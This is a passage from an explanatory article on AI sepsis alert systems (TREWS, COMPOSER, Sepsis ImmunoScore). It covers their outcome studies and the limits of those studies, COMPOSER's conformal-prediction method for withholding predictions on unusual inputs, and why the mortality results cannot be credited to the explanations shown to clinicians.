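| Let staff override or stop the system | AI Act, Article 14 | None of the three |
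| Explain a decision to the affected person | AI Act, Article 86 | Mainly the decision-maker's own account |

The available-input display matches a regulator's wording most closely, although researchers have studied it least. They have studied feature importance much more, but it isn't the most direct way to meet any demand in the table. Several demands are for documents about the model as a whole, which no explanation of a single prediction can replace.

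### Sepsis alerts in use

These systems are well suited to sepsis because early treatment matters and the first signs are easy to miss. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, monitors patients' electronic records. When it raises an alert, a clinician can open a page showing the findings behind the alert and record whether they think the patient has sepsis.

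In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022), TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before they had received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, those whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had a 3.3 percentage point lower risk of dying in hospital (a relative reduction of 18.7%) than those whose alert was not confirmed in that time.

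The TREWS comparison was not randomised, so clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner for patients with obvious sepsis or on days when the ward was quiet, and either could affect survival. Adjustment can remove only the differences that the researchers measured. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the result concerns how quickly clinicians responded to TREWS, not whether having TREWS is better than having no system.

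COMPOSER, a deep learning system from the University of California San Diego, alerts nurses in the emergency department and lists the main features behind the risk score. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared patients with sepsis at two emergency departments during the 705 days before the system was introduced and the 145 days after, with 6,217 patients in total.

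The in-hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than the researchers' model predicted for the same period without COMPOSER, a relative fall of 17%, or roughly from 11% to 9%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 3.5 points. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments rose by five percentage points. Because this was a before-and-after study, changes other than the software could have contributed to these results, and 145 days is a short time.

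The FDA authorised a third system, Sepsis ImmunoScore, as a medical device in April 2024. It combines up to 22 measurements into a risk score and places the patient in one of four risk categories. The main study behind it tested how well the score identified patients with sepsis, not whether using it saved lives, so the authorisation does not establish that the system improves outcomes.

### Withholding a prediction

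COMPOSER doesn't always give a prediction. If a patient's data look too unfamiliar, perhaps because of missing values or an error, it labels the case "indeterminate". It does this with a method called conformal prediction, which works roughly as follows:

1. The developers set aside reference patients whose outcomes they know.
2. The software measures how unusual the new patient's data are compared with theirs.
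3. It calculates the share of reference patients who are at least as unusual.
4. If that share is below a chosen limit, it withholds the prediction.

Suppose the toy model had 1,000 reference patients and a limit of 5%. Someone enters a lactate of 40 instead of 4.0, and only four reference patients have data that unusual. That is 0.4%, which is below the limit, so the software gives no risk figure. COMPOSER compares the new patient with two groups, patients with sepsis and patients without, and withholds its prediction if the new patient resembles neither.

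This protects clinicians from one kind of wrong advice without requiring them to spot the mistake on a chart. It can't catch a wrong value that looks ordinary, such as another patient's lactate. It may also withhold predictions for patients with rare but genuine values, some of whom are very sick.

In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (2021), Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues tested the method on past records. COMPOSER withheld about 8% of its predictions for patients with sepsis and 20% for those without. This difference may be partly because sicker patients have fuller records.

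A withheld prediction needs its own message on the screen. If staff see only alerts, they can't distinguish "low risk" from "no prediction", and a busy nurse could easily take both as reassuring. A message such as "No prediction: lactate value needs checking" would be much more useful and fit the FDA's advice about unexpected inputs.

### Why the explanation can't take the credit

TREWS and COMPOSER both show clinicians some of the reasons for an alert, and studies of both found lower mortality. The lower mortality doesn't show that the explanations helped. When the San Diego hospitals introduced COMPOSER, staff received the alert, the list of features and a new way of responding all at once. The alert may have caused the whole reduction by sending a nurse to the bedside sooner, even if the list made no difference or slowed people down.

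The TREWS study can't show whether the listed findings influenced clinicians, because they had the same information available whether or not they confirmed an alert quickly. Those who confirmed one quickly may have trusted the findings, or they may have examined the patient and ignored the list.

A hospital that already uses an alert system could test whether explanations affect treatment or survival by sending the same alerts to every ward and showing the explanation only in randomly chosen wards. Any difference beyond chance would then be due to the explanation, and no patient would have to go without the alert.
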